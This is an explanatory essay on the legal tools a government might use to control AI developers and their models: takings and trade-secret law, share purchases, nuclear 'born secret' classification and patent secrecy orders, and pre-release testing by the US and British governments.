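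The justices disagreed about how much the government owed. The mine had lost $36,128.96 during those months. A lower court had awarded the company $2,241.26, mainly for higher wages it had paid to comply with a government board's decision. Four justices thought that a government that runs a business must bear its losses like any other owner. Justice Reed thought the government owed only for the losses it had caused, and the other four would have paid nothing. The company had not appealed for more, so it received about 6 percent of what it had lost.

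Suppose the government ran an AI developer for five months, during which the developer lost $5 billion, $300 million of it because of the government's own decisions. The first four justices would have made the government bear the whole $5 billion, while Reed would have made it bear only the $300 million. The owner would normally also be entitled to the reasonable value of the use of its business, but nobody rents out whole frontier developers, so a court would have no market price to go by.

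A developer would much prefer to show that the seizure was unlawful, because a judge could then stop it, as in the steel case. If Congress had authorised the seizure, the developer would generally have to give up the model and sue for payment afterwards.

### Patents and copyrighted code

Congress created a similar arrangement for inventions and creative works. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, an owner whose patent or copyright the government infringes can sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get a court order to stop the government's use. The same rule protects contractors who use a patented invention for the government with its consent.

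Officials can win large concessions just by threatening to use this power. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to buy generic versions of the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer, which held the patent, cut its price to the government by almost half.

In AI, section 1498 would cover a patented training method or the code that engineers write to run a model, but probably not the weights. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights have no copyright because a mathematical process, not a human author, produces them. He adds that most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power, management and technical know-how, which are hard to patent. Developers therefore rely on trade secrets, which are valuable information that a company takes care to keep from competitors. If the government copied a developer's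 weights, the developer would probably have to argue that the government had taken a trade secret, and the main precedent for that claim concerns pesticides.

### Monsanto's trade secrets

To register a pesticide for sale in the United States, a company has to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. The EPA could use the data when considering a rival's application, and could publish some of it. Monsanto sued, claiming that the agency was taking its property without compensation.

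In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets that state law treats as property. Monsanto would have kept its own copy of the data it gave the EPA, but the court thought this made no difference, because a trade secret is valuable only while its owner can keep others from using it. The same reasoning should apply to a developer that still has its weights after the government copies them.

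The court judged whether the EPA had taken anything by what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data. Congress had changed the pesticide law twice, so the court ruled separately on each period.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided at the time | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about whether the agency could use or publish the data | No |
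| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An explicit guarantee that the agency would not publish trade secrets or use them for rivals | Yes, unless arbitration gave Monsanto enough money |
| After 30 September 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new ingredients, then use for rivals; publication of much of the safety data at any time | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the rules and still submitted its data because it wanted to sell pesticides. The court wrote that a voluntary submission on known terms, in exchange for the benefits of registration, "can hardly be called a taking". For the earliest period, the court found that the Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee confidentiality and gave even less assurance about how an agency might use data internally.

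Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period. She thought a law that threatened officials with criminal penalties gave companies at least as good a reason to expect secrecy as the later guarantee did. She therefore believed that publishing the old data would have been a taking. She thought the lower court needed to find out more about what Monsanto had expected before anyone could judge the EPA's internal use of the data.

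The law is still unsettled, and Musser notes that the Supreme Court has not taken another case about a government taking trade secrets since *Monsanto*. In 2015, in a case about raisins, the Court held that the government cannot demand property in return for permission to sell an ordinary product, because that permission is not a special benefit. The ruling could help a developer if the government ever required it to hand over a model as a condition of release. AI companies have begun to use these arguments. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. In March 2026 a judge declined to block the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secrets, and xAI appealed.

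### One model under two test agreements

Suppose a developer gives the NSA a copy of a model's weights for a month of testing. The agency keeps the copy, and a year later its analysts are using the model to search foreign networks for flaws. Whether the developer can claim compensation depends heavily on the agreement it signed with the agency.

Under the first agreement, the agency promised to keep the model secret, use it only to measure its hacking ability, and delete it after 90 days. Like Monsanto between 1972 and 1978, the developer relied on an explicit promise and could argue that the agency took its property by breaking it. The developer would probably also sue for breach of contract, since judges tend to treat a broken government promise as a contract dispute when the parties have a contract. For either claim, it would have to show that the official who signed the agreement had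 the authority to bind the government.

Under the second agreement, the developer supplied the model "for national security purposes" and accepted that the government could keep it and use it for any authorised mission. The agency is doing what the developer allowed, so the developer has almost no claim. Its position resembles Monsanto's after 1978 and is arguably weaker, because Monsanto had to submit its data to sell its products, while the developer could have refused the test. If the developer signed only because officials had threatened to block its sales, it could argue that its consent was not voluntary, but it would need good evidence of the threat.

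An agreement that does not address later use would leave the developer in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972. A bare promise to follow the framework under Executive Order 14409 might not be much better.

Even a developer with the first agreement might not receive much. In *Monsanto* the court discussed compensation for the loss in a trade secret's market value. If the NSA kept the model secret and the developer continued selling it to everyone else, the government would argue that it owed no more than an ordinary licence fee. It would owe far more if it published the weights or gave them to a competitor. Musser adds that governments sometimes owe nothing for property they take in an emergency, so officials who believed a model was dangerous might try to avoid paying.

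### What a seized model needs

A government that seizes an AI model's weights needs computers, software and people who know how to use both before it can run the model. A seized steel mill, by contrast, can make steel the next day if the workers turn up. To stay at the frontier, the government also needs new versions of the model.

Computers are the easiest part of running a model for an intelligence agency. A model with a trillion parameters needs roughly two trillion operations to produce each token, or fewer if it uses only some of its parameters at a time. Producing 5,000 tokens a second would take 25 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second. In practice it might take several times as many, because chips rarely run at full speed when generating text. The agency could buy that many chips for its own analysts, but it would need far more to serve the developer's customers.

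People would be harder to keep. Truman's commerce secretary told the steel companies' presidents to manage their own mills for the government. According to Counsel Stack's *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, a later case, the coal company's president also ran his mine for the government during further seizures, and the strikes ended when the government took over. AI engineers might well leave instead. The government can't force them to stay, and rival companies would be eager to hire them. They would take the developer's most valuable know-how with them, including what it had learned from failed training runs.

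A seized model would change little without the people who trained it. It might still be good enough for translating documents. A hacking model would lose its value faster, because defenders would use newer models to find and repair the flaws it exploits.

A test hosted by the developer gives a government almost none of what it would need to run and develop a frontier model itself. A test on government machines gives it the weights, the software and the computers to run them, and perhaps some cleared engineers who know the system. The agency can then keep its copy of the model, so it has little need to seize anything. An ordinary contract to run a model on classified networks provides just as much, usually with updates, for as long as the contract lasts. Neither kind of test provides the staff who could train the next model, although developers sometimes lend technical staff to evaluators.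 Testing therefore makes it easier for a government to keep one model but does little to help it take over a developer.

### Shares in AI companies

A government can also buy shares in a developer. On 5 June 2026, the day he signed his memorandum on national security uses of AI, President Trump said his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) cites press reports that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government buying shares. A purchase on agreed terms would not be appropriation, but it would look more like it if officials had threatened to restrict the company's sales.

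The government has already taken stakes in many companies. In August 2025 it bought 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly with grant money it had already promised the company. It has also arranged a stake in the mining company MP Materials and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives it a permanent say in certain decisions, such as moving jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted about 20 companies in which the Trump administration held stakes. By November the number had reached 40, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026).

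These deals differ from Truman's seizure because the companies agreed to them. Few laws expressly let the government take shares in exchange for grants or permits, but Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that several are broad enough not to rule it out. The article adds that a company that has formally consented is unlikely to sue, even if it felt it had no choice.

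Owning shares doesn't by itself give the government access to a model. Intel announced that the government would get no board seat or special right to information, and would mostly vote as the board recommended. A golden share in an AI developer could be much more intrusive if it covered the release of new models or the choice of customers. A contract would then give the government a kind of power that it used over Anthropic in June through export controls.

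Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, proposed a much larger measure, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the biggest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), published on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that this would be a taking, whatever Sanders called it, because shares are private property and the plan aims at control of the companies as well as revenue. It argues that if calling the measure a tax were enough, the government could take half of anyone's house in the same way.

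Sanders's defenders could reply that courts have nearly always upheld taxes against claims that they were takings. But most taxes let owners choose how to pay, while this one would transfer half of each company to the government. The objection seems stronger, although no court has ruled on a tax quite like it.

### Arguments over public control

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth. He also thinks a few billionaires should not control such an important technology. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, goes further. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the government should seize it under the Defense Production Act without compensating its owners. But the act no longer contains a power to requisition property,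 and the Constitution would require payment even if Congress restored that power.

Some people in the industry accept part of this case. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better" if building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) were a government project, though he added that this did not seem very likely. He did not say what such a project would mean for OpenAI's shareholders. Futurism, which reported his remarks, also quoted Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warning that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it took people's jobs and refused to help the military.

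Opponents worry most about what the government would do with the power. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, feared that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and lead to Chinese-style social control. The Volokh Conspiracy asked Sanders's supporters whether they wanted Trump to run the AI industry, and argued that a government monopoly would make a dangerous technology more dangerous. This is a good objection to total state ownership, but a weaker one to a minority stake that gives the government no say in how the company runs.

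The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects even "soft" nationalisation through shares or profit-sharing, because officials would end up deciding which companies and uses of AI deserve support. It prefers broad taxes and general rules, which could address Sanders's complaint about wealth but not his objection to private control. Another essay, *Soft Nationalization*, doubts that the government could take over AI the way it ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, because the industry now has tens of thousands of participants and more than $1 trillion in private funding.

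State ownership could also drive away foreign customers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government, just as Americans distrust Huawei. Customers at home would have reason for doubt too, because a government with a large stake in a developer would lose money whenever its own testers found a danger serious enough to delay that developer's next model.

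## Classifying what private developers know

A government can gain some control over a model without taking the developer's weights, staff or shares, by making part of the developer's knowledge secret. If a training method became a state secret, the developer could not publish it or teach it to engineers who lack security clearances, which foreign engineers can rarely get. American law lets the government impose secrecy on private knowledge about nuclear weapons and on inventions in patent applications. Ordinary classification rarely covers private knowledge, but a classified test can bring a developer's knowledge under it.

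### Restricted Data

Unlike most secrets, nuclear weapons information becomes secret without an official deciding that it should be. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, about producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and about using that material to generate energy.

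The definition has no exception for private work. On the usual reading, a bomb design that a physicist works out at home from published papers is a government secret until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret."

The act punishes the physicist for communicating the idea, not for having it. The maximum penalty is life in prison for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and ten years for someone who merely has reason to believe the data will be used that way. The government can also ask a court to prevent the disclosure.

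The government has seldom classified private research under the act. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) once described SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, as the only case. It corrected itself after the Energy Department's head of classification recalled at least one other, involving a similar laser technique.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The doctrine's main test in court began when Howard Morland, a freelance writer, used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He wrote an article about it for a political magazine, *The Progressive*, which sent the draft to the Energy Department in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

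The ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, depended largely on whether a combination of public facts can be secret. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find what Morland had found, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the government from stopping publication. The government replied that some of the material had never been published, and that the danger came from explaining certain concepts together for the first time. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped develop American nuclear weapons, supported the government in a sworn statement.

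Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction in March. He doubted that the article was a "do-it yourself" guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry to build, but thought it could save a medium-sized country from some false starts. Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American one. Warren also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might help cause a nuclear war. The same reasoning could justify secrecy about almost any technology with even a small chance of killing millions of people.

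Parts of the case itself soon became secret. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin held a closed hearing on whether to lift the injunction. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, Warren answered in a classified opinion that the defendants were never allowed to read. When an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs in a public library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the government reclassified them and closed the library. The Energy Department also classified a letter in which government physicists had listed public sources for the supposed secret, and seven newspapers printed it.

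In September a small Wisconsin newspaper published another letter, by the computer programmer Charles Hansen, that explained much the same ideas as Morland's article. The government then dropped the case, although an appeals court had already heard the arguments. *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No appeals court has ruled on whether the government can constitutionally apply the doctrine to private research, so the main precedent is one trial judge's preliminary decision.

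### Ordinary classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for most other secrets. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or commissioned it. The information must also fit a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. A training method that OpenAI's engineers invent with the company's own money does not meet the first condition, even if it would be very useful to China.

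Under the rules for companies with security clearances, a company's own information is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information the company received earlier, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. A test could give the developer classified information, and a research contract could give the government a proprietary interest. Buying shares in the developer probably wouldn't give the government that interest, because shareholders don't own a company's information.

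It is less clear whether an agency "controls" weights that a developer has put on the agency's machines. The executive order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. An agency doesn't originate a developer's weights, so holding a copy shouldn't count as control, but a government lawyer might well argue that it does.

### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions that the government neither owns nor controls. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) shows sensitive applications to defence and other agencies. If the head of an interested agency is of the opinion that publication would harm national security (USPTO, 2025), the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. FAS noted in its account of the 2018 figures that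 the government had not released its current criteria.

*Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's collection of patent office figures, shows 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 financial year. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020. The Navy sponsored 168 of them, the Air Force 113 and the NSA only two. Private inventors without government ties received none, down from 25 in 2023. For 2025, the video *Your patent sucks* gives 18 orders on such inventors and a total of 6,543 orders in force.

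Inventors can claim compensation for the harm a secrecy order does and for the government's use of the invention, once the patent office has found that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. For example, if the agency valued a secret training method at $4 million and the developer valued it at $10 million, the agency could pay $3 million and the developer could sue for the other $7 million. The developer's valuation would be hard to prove because it could not show the method to possible buyers.

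A developer can avoid most of this by relying on trade secrets instead of applying for a patent, so the act probably misses much of what AI companies know.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The closest precedent for voluntary testing comes from cryptography. Until the 1970s the NSA had little competition in the field. Then academics began publishing strong encryption methods, including one from Stanford in 1976 that let two strangers agree on a secret key over a public line. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its conferences might break arms export rules. Martin Hellman, one of the Stanford inventors, presented his students' papers himself that autumn because the university's lawyer thought the students would be more vulnerable if the government prosecuted.

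In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a group in Seattle that had designed a cheap voice scrambler. It withdrew both orders after protests. The same year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring a licence to publish ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials, convened by the American Council on Education, proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers could ignore its requests. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints would damage research.

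Many researchers took part in the review, and the NSA objected to only a few papers. Public cryptography flourished despite the review. But it had more effect on at least one company, Xerox, which in 1989 withheld a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle at the NSA's request. Outsiders saw the paper only because someone leaked it and a programmer, John Gilmore, posted it online.

The review shows that a security agency can examine private research for years without taking control of it. It worked partly because the authors were mostly professors, who had little to lose by refusing. An AI developer with government contracts has more to lose, as Xerox did, and since June's export controls it also knows that the government can stop its sales. The NSA could also gain more from using an unreleased model than it did from reading papers early, since it would have seen most of them within months anyway.

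### A method, the weights, an answer and a score

These rules would treat four things a developer might know in very different ways. The first, a training method, isn't Restricted Data unless it concerns nuclear weapons or materials, even if it makes a model much better at physics. If the developer invented it privately and doesn't seek a patent, the government has no obvious way to classify it. The government would have a much stronger case for classifying it if the developer had built it around classified data or under a government contract.

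The weights are harder to assess. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, suggests that weights might be born secret if they contain nuclear secrets that the public can retrieve. If the developer can prevent the model from revealing those secrets, perhaps only its answers would be born secret. On this view, open weights are more likely to be born secret than the same weights behind filters.

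This distinction is sensible policy, but it fits the statute poorly. The act defines Restricted Data by its subject, not by how easily someone can get at it, so a filter wouldn't change whether the weights contain any. The developer has a better argument that the weights are a trillion numbers, none of which describes a bomb, and so aren't "data concerning" weapons. If a court disagreed, the developer could hardly keep the model on ordinary servers or let uncleared staff work on it, which would give the government nearly as much control as seizing it.

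A model's answer describing a weapon is the easiest of the four to fit under the act, if the weapon is nuclear. Zhang and Henderson think such an answer could well communicate Restricted Data even if the model assembled it from public sources, as Morland did. But there is no equivalent doctrine for chemical and biological weapons or hacking, although governments test models for all of them. If a privately developed model wrote a correct recipe for a nerve agent, export controls or criminal law might stop the developer from spreading it, but the recipe would not be classified at birth.

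The government designs the tasks in a classified benchmark and produces the score, so the NSA can classify the score from the start. The developer's results on its own tests still belong to the developer, even if they support the same conclusion. If the developer hosted the classified benchmark, the tasks would end up in its logs, so the agency would have to use sanitised questions or a secure network.

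### After a classified test

Testing can bring private knowledge under government control, mainly by mixing it with government secrets. Suppose a model describes a step in building a warhead, and cleared specialists confirm that the step would work. The developer's cleared staff learn from the test that the description is correct, and that confirmation is a government secret. For the same reason, the Energy Department normally tells its staff not to comment on whether public claims about nuclear weapons are accurate.

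The confirmation also puts the developer in a worse legal position. A company that releases a model without knowing what it contains can argue that it had no reason to expect harm, but that argument is harder to make after a government expert has warned the company. Zhang and Henderson point out that Judge Warren seemed to infer from the danger of the article itself that there was reason to expect harm, and that AI companies' public warnings about their own models could count against them. This gives developers a perverse incentive to avoid both warnings and tests. But avoiding a voluntary test might not keep the government away. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Energy Department could already subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs if it suspected a leak of nuclear information.

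When *The Progressive* asked officials to check its article, the government got an injunction against publication. AI developers have so far fared better, since Anthropic was allowed to build its nuclear classifier from the list the NNSA gave it. A developer can usually act on what its cleared staff learn if doing so doesn't reveal the secret, for example by delaying a release or blocking a broad subject. Blocking one precise question is riskier, because users could probe the filter and discover which detail mattered.

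People who get security clearances sign lifelong agreements that normally require them to submit relevant writing for review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Engineers at an AI company would sign different agreements, but the case shows that courts take such promises seriously.

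A developer could protect itself by recording what its staff already knew before the test. Suppose its uncleared engineers find a jailbreak in March, and the NSA finds the same one in a classified test in April. If the developer publishes a paper on the jailbreak in May, it could look like a leak unless dated records show that the engineers found the jailbreak themselves. With those records, the developer should remain free to describe the discovery unless it has agreed otherwise. It would help even more if the test agreement stated that the developer's earlier and independent discoveries remain its own.

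The public may learn very little in any case. In July 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before moving ahead with a release, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026). His silence doesn't show that any of the changes were classified, since a company may have commercial reasons to withhold such details.

### Marc Andreessen's account

The best-known claim that officials wanted to classify AI research comes from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In July 2024, while explaining why the two supported Trump, Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told them that the government made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction" (Fortune, 2024). He called his account verbatim.

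Horowitz gave a milder version in February 2026, in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He recalled telling one official that restricting AI models amounted to outlawing mathematics. The official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and said the government had done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version the official said the government had this power when Horowitz challenged him, while Andreessen described something closer to a threat to use it.

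No recording has come out to verify Andreessen's account, and no official has publicly confirmed the remark. He called his meetings with the administration "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), and they helped persuade him to back Trump, so he was not a neutral witness. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* shows that Altman, who is sometimes cited as contradicting Andreessen, was denying a different claim, that the administration planned to let only a few companies build AI. David Sacks endorsed Andreessen's account in March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group, but the clip he shared, like Altman's denial, was about start-ups.

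An official may well have said something like this, since the born-secret doctrine is real. But physics as a whole did not become secret, and no current law would let the government classify linear algebra. The Biden administration's public measures mostly required companies to report on their models. Some of the secrecy that start-ups now complain about came under Trump, whose administration has kept its testing criteria secret. Techdirt, a technology blog, asked how Andreessen Horowitz could reconcile this secrecy with its support for small companies, given complaints that it favours large ones.

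### Objections to a born-secret doctrine for AI

The main constitutional objection to classifying private research is that it is a prior restraint, an order that stops someone from speaking before a court has found the speech unlawful. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren treated his own case differently, partly because the Pentagon Papers were historical and partly because Congress had passed a law specifically on nuclear data. Congress has not passed a law like that on AI.

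Courts haven't settled the question for patents either. Aftergood (2007) wrote in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007* that nobody had successfully challenged the constitutionality of secrecy orders on private inventors. In 2000, an appeals court decided that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That ruling would help a developer who wanted to publish a training method, but it is less clear that it would help with weights, which people run but can't read.

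Some writers on AI policy have proposed classifying advanced AI research, following the example of the Atomic Energy Act. Their best argument is that once an important training method leaks, a rival state can copy it for almost nothing, however well the developer guards its model weights. But bomb designs have few civilian uses, while a training method may improve both a hacking model and a medical one. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside researchers to find faults in the models, and it would not stop other countries from discovering the method themselves. Horowitz objects that secrecy failed even for the atomic bomb, because Soviet spies stole the design. He goes too far in concluding that it achieved nothing, since it may still have slowed countries with less effective spies.

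Zhang and Henderson want the government to explain how existing nuclear rules apply to AI before anyone extends them. They propose clear thresholds and a regular way for small developers, who lack the big companies' contacts, to have their models checked. They give priority to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, and to systems that could rediscover nuclear secrets through their own research. But they doubt that restricting information will work for long if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct such secrets. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and Zhang and Henderson say the government classified his work. Phillips wanted to show that the country needed tighter control of plutonium. A bomb-maker would still need plutonium, however good a model's instructions were.

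## Testing by foreign governments

Most of the frontier models AISI tests belong to foreign companies. An American developer that sends a model to the British government has fewer legal remedies if the test goes wrong than it would have at home. The US government also has an interest in who sees the model and when. In September 2026 the White House acted on that interest by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI.

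### Legal remedies against another state

Suppose AISI tests an American company's model and GCHQ then uses the answers in ways the developer never agreed to. The developer could not easily sue at home, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign governments from most lawsuits in American courts. An exception for commercial dealings might cover a breach of the testing contract, but covert use by an intelligence service would be harder to fit under any exception. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's lawsuit accusing Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware. The exception he relied on applies only when the whole wrong happens in the United States, and the court found that part of it had happened abroad. A lawsuit over misuse by analysts at GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham would face the same problem.

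The developer could sue in England for breach of contract or confidence, but it would have to overcome the British laws that let GCHQ reuse what it receives. The US Constitution's requirement to compensate owners for taken property doesn't bind Britain. The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply, protects companies' possessions, and foreign owners can also rely on international law's rules on compensation. It is unclear whether these protections would cover a copied model. The United States and Britain have no investment treaty that would let the company go to arbitration.

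In practice, the developer would probably stop sending models or ask the US government to complain. The US government might not want a quarrel with its closest intelligence partner over one company's transcripts. It may also want to stop tests that the developer is happy with.

### How AISI came to test American models

In June 2023 the British government announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give it early or priority access to their models. At the Bletchley summit that November, leading developers supported government testing before release. These were political promises with no penalty for breaking them.

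On 1 April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding that linked their new institutes. They planned to align their testing methods, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. They also planned to share information, subject to national law and their contracts, so a developer's contract with one institute can limit what that institute passes to the other. The memorandum gave neither institute a right of access to any company's model, so AISI still had to persuade each developer to grant it.

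The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed late in 2024. Each institute ran its own tests. On the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 percent and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. On AISI's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36 percent and the best comparison model solved 46 percent. The second tester was useful because a government with only one of these results could easily have been too sure about whether o1 was better at hacking.

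### The request of September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only, and AISI was not one of them. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

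On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in Parliament about the missing model. Burnham replied in general terms that AI posed risks to national security and could also improve it (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that according to Anthropic no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He added that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He worded this carefully and did not claim that AISI sees every important model.

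On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, an unnamed official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners got access, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

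The policy may explain why AISI got Astra but not Mythos 5.1. Sam Altman said in early September that the administration had already reviewed Astra, according to Al Bayan's *ألتمان*, so American testing may have finished before AISI's began. Unfinished American tests are a less convincing explanation for Mythos 5.1, because selected American organisations were already using it. But the White House also wanted time to secure American systems, which could take months after testing ended. Anthropic did not publicly blame the White House's request. Stan's (2026) *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* reported that the company wrote it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to bring in more partners, including international ones.

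Even a short wait can use up the time for pre-release testing. If a developer gives the US government access to a model 30 days before release, and AISI has to wait 25 days for the American tests to finish, AISI has five days left. The White House cited no law that required the companies to comply, but the companies had seen in June that the government could bar all foreign nationals from accessing a model.

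On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributed the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said Britain had worked with the US government and developers for weeks to "retain access" to models before their release (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). The reported request had not mentioned Google, so the Argon tests don't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing.

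Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two press reports. The interruption may have been longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 for 40 days by the time the reversal became public.

### British testing since October

OpenAI has since given AISI at least one new model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute published results for the model on 1 December, and OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. There is no public sign that Anthropic has given AISI Mythos 5.1.

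Nothing in British law would prevent another interruption. On 13 October Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, told the business committee that the whole system was voluntary for the moment (Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026)). Britain has some influence without legal powers. Anthropic's representative told the committee that the company would withdraw a model if AISI or an intelligence agency showed convincing evidence that it was dangerous, and OpenAI's representative said OpenAI would investigate such a warning immediately. The OpenAI representative added that the company doesn't always control a model that someone else hosts, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

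In November the committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers over model access. It wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not help with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A developer under an American order not to share its model would have to break one country's law or stay out of Britain.

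The American position also remains unsettled after the reversal. Conner's question about whether the unpublished framework allows sharing with foreign governments is still open, and the White House could make the same request for the next model.

### What the Five Eyes share

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies share much of what they collect. Their partnership grew out of a signals-intelligence agreement that the Americans and British signed in March 1946 and published in 2010. The two sides agreed to exchange intercepted foreign messages, the results of code-breaking, information about foreign communications equipment and, with limited exceptions, their methods. Neither could pass the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially unless the other consented. The current terms are secret.

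Testing an American model doesn't obviously fall under the 1946 agreement, because the model's answers aren't foreign communications. But a method developed from the test could. If the NSA turned a jailbreak into a way to read a foreign ministry's messages, that would be the kind of method the partners have long exchanged. GCHQ could then get the jailbreak even if no British body had tested the model.

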